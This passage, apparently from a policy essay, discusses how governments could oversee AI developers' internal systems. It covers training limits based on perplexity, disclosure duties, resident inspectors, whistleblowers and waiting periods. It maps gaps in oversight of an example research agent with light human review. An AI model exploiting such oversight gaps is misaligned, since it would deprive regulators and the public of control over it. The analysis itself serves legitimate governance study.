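OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed fixed points of this kind in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a starting date.

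The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. A developer can measure this throughout a training run, before anyone uses the model for work. But the result depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would need a common test. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the other measurements in Pachocki's proposal would matter a great deal.

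Americans for Responsible Innovation would legally require each developer's framework to state when development must stop. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the preferred response would be to halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute.

| Tool | What someone examines | When | Who does it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
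| Disclosure of research automation | Compute used for autonomous research, and human review of the output | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | The developer reports and the government can examine | Not yet; it is a proposal for federal law |
| Embedded evaluators | Models and safety practices, from inside the company | During ordinary work | Independent evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary commitments; Amodei proposes a law |
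| Waiting period | A new model, before it helps build successors | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days proposed | Anthropic; under the proposed law, an agency could extend the wait | Only as Anthropic's own rule |
| Limits on training | Perplexity, other measurements, and progress in monitoring AI | Before a model crosses each limit | Developers | Only if companies agree to it |

### When a regulator needs facts to ask for facts

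A regulator usually establishes that a law applies to a company, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal systems. To establish that the law applies, the regulator may need to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses, but it may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

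The European Commission could have difficulty showing that the EU's AI Act applies to the example agent, because the evidence is in the company's files. The Commission might need to prove that engineers in the Union use the agent, or that its repairs are essential to a service for customers.

Part of this problem is that regulators lack legal power, which legislators can fix by letting an agency investigate whether a law applies. US courts have long enforced such inquiries. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe manufacturer refused to give the Secretary of Labor payroll records from plants it said the law did not cover. The Supreme Court upheld the demand without first deciding whether the law covered those plants. With a similar power, an AI regulator could ask a developer which of its internal systems can start training runs, and decide the legal status of each system later.

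A regulator with that power would still have to know which companies to ask. Regulating the company itself makes this easier, because large spending leaves evidence with investors, chip suppliers and cloud providers. With a general disclosure duty, the regulator then doesn't have to name a particular system. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system they are "training, storing, or deploying". That duty would cover the example agent even if no official knew it existed.

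Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Current federal review falls short of this because it is tied to release. The government asks companies for voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a model with no release date has no date for review to begin. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the strongest bills in Congress, also ties review to release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing regime that requires approval before release.

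### Registration, resident inspectors and whistleblowers

Registration is the easiest way to give a regulator a starting point. New York requires large developers to renew their registration every two years, but not to list their internal systems. Legislators could require such a list, though one that covered every version would be out of date within a week. A list of the systems with permission to start training runs or change live software would stay current longer and give the regulator more information. A developer that ignored the registration requirement would still be hard to find.

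Resident inspectors can see much more. Kwon and Casper note that those at US nuclear plants have real-time access to monitoring data. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its proposed examination team on a closer parallel, the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Unlike an evaluator under a voluntary commitment, these examiners would report to a government that could impose penalties.

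The nuclear comparison is limited in practice because a reactor stays in one place, while the example agent can run in several rented data centres and the company can copy it in minutes. An inspector would learn little by walking around the building and would mainly need the company's logs and credential records. Inspectors may also grow too close to a company they see every day, so Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes rotating them and restricting their moves into jobs at companies they have examined.

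Whistleblowers can reveal an unregistered company or a system that its managers have hidden from inspectors. Kwon and Casper consider protecting them essential, because insiders may be the only reliable source of evidence about violations. But an employee has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters legally and risk their career to report it. If agents do most of the research, fewer employees will see any particular fault. A whistleblower is also more likely to report misconduct than a routine decision to give an agent another permission.

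In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting could win very large majorities in Congress. These measures might need such majorities, since overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Trade secrets, delay and expertise

Kwon and Casper accept that AI companies have legitimate secrets about how they build and test models. A regulator that held every leading developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for spies. Confidentiality rules prevent official publication but not theft, so it is safer to collect less. A competitor would learn little about how to train a model from a report that 40% of the example agent's compute went to research and that people reviewed 1% of the results. Inspectors could examine more sensitive material on the company's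 premises without taking copies.

Delay is a stronger objection to waiting periods and approvals than to disclosure. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of the next Claude by six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the law required all of them to wait, each would fall less far behind the others, but no less far behind developers in other countries.

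Slow approvals could also hold up safety research. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a nonprofit, proposes a time limit on government reviews of models before release, after which the company may go ahead. A similar limit for internal use would protect researchers from an agency that never answered, but an overworked agency could approve a dangerous AI agent by missing the deadline. Anthropic's exception for safety work avoids that risk, although it would give companies an incentive to describe more of their research as safety work.

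Some critics fear that the largest companies would write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that requirements aimed at companies with large legal teams would let incumbents keep newcomers out. A high spending threshold weakens this objection, because newcomers would have no duties until their spending reached it. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against the officials who would control AI companies. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint limits emergency orders to 72 hours unless the government goes to court.

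Regulators may also lack the skill to judge what they receive. The Cato Institute considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. As an example of industry self-regulation, it cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry helps regulate itself. Lawfare describes a similar body for AI whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to stifle it, and Lawfare proposes to address these concerns by designing its governance carefully.

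Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners instead, because no healthy market in private verification exists yet. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would also add government capacity by strengthening the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and having it measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

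The expertise a regulator needs depends on the duty. A regulator with time and access to the logs can check that an engineer really read 40 of the example agent's 4,000 grades. But judging whether 40 was enough to catch a subtle error in the successor's training data requires someone who understands AI research, and most of those people work for the companies.
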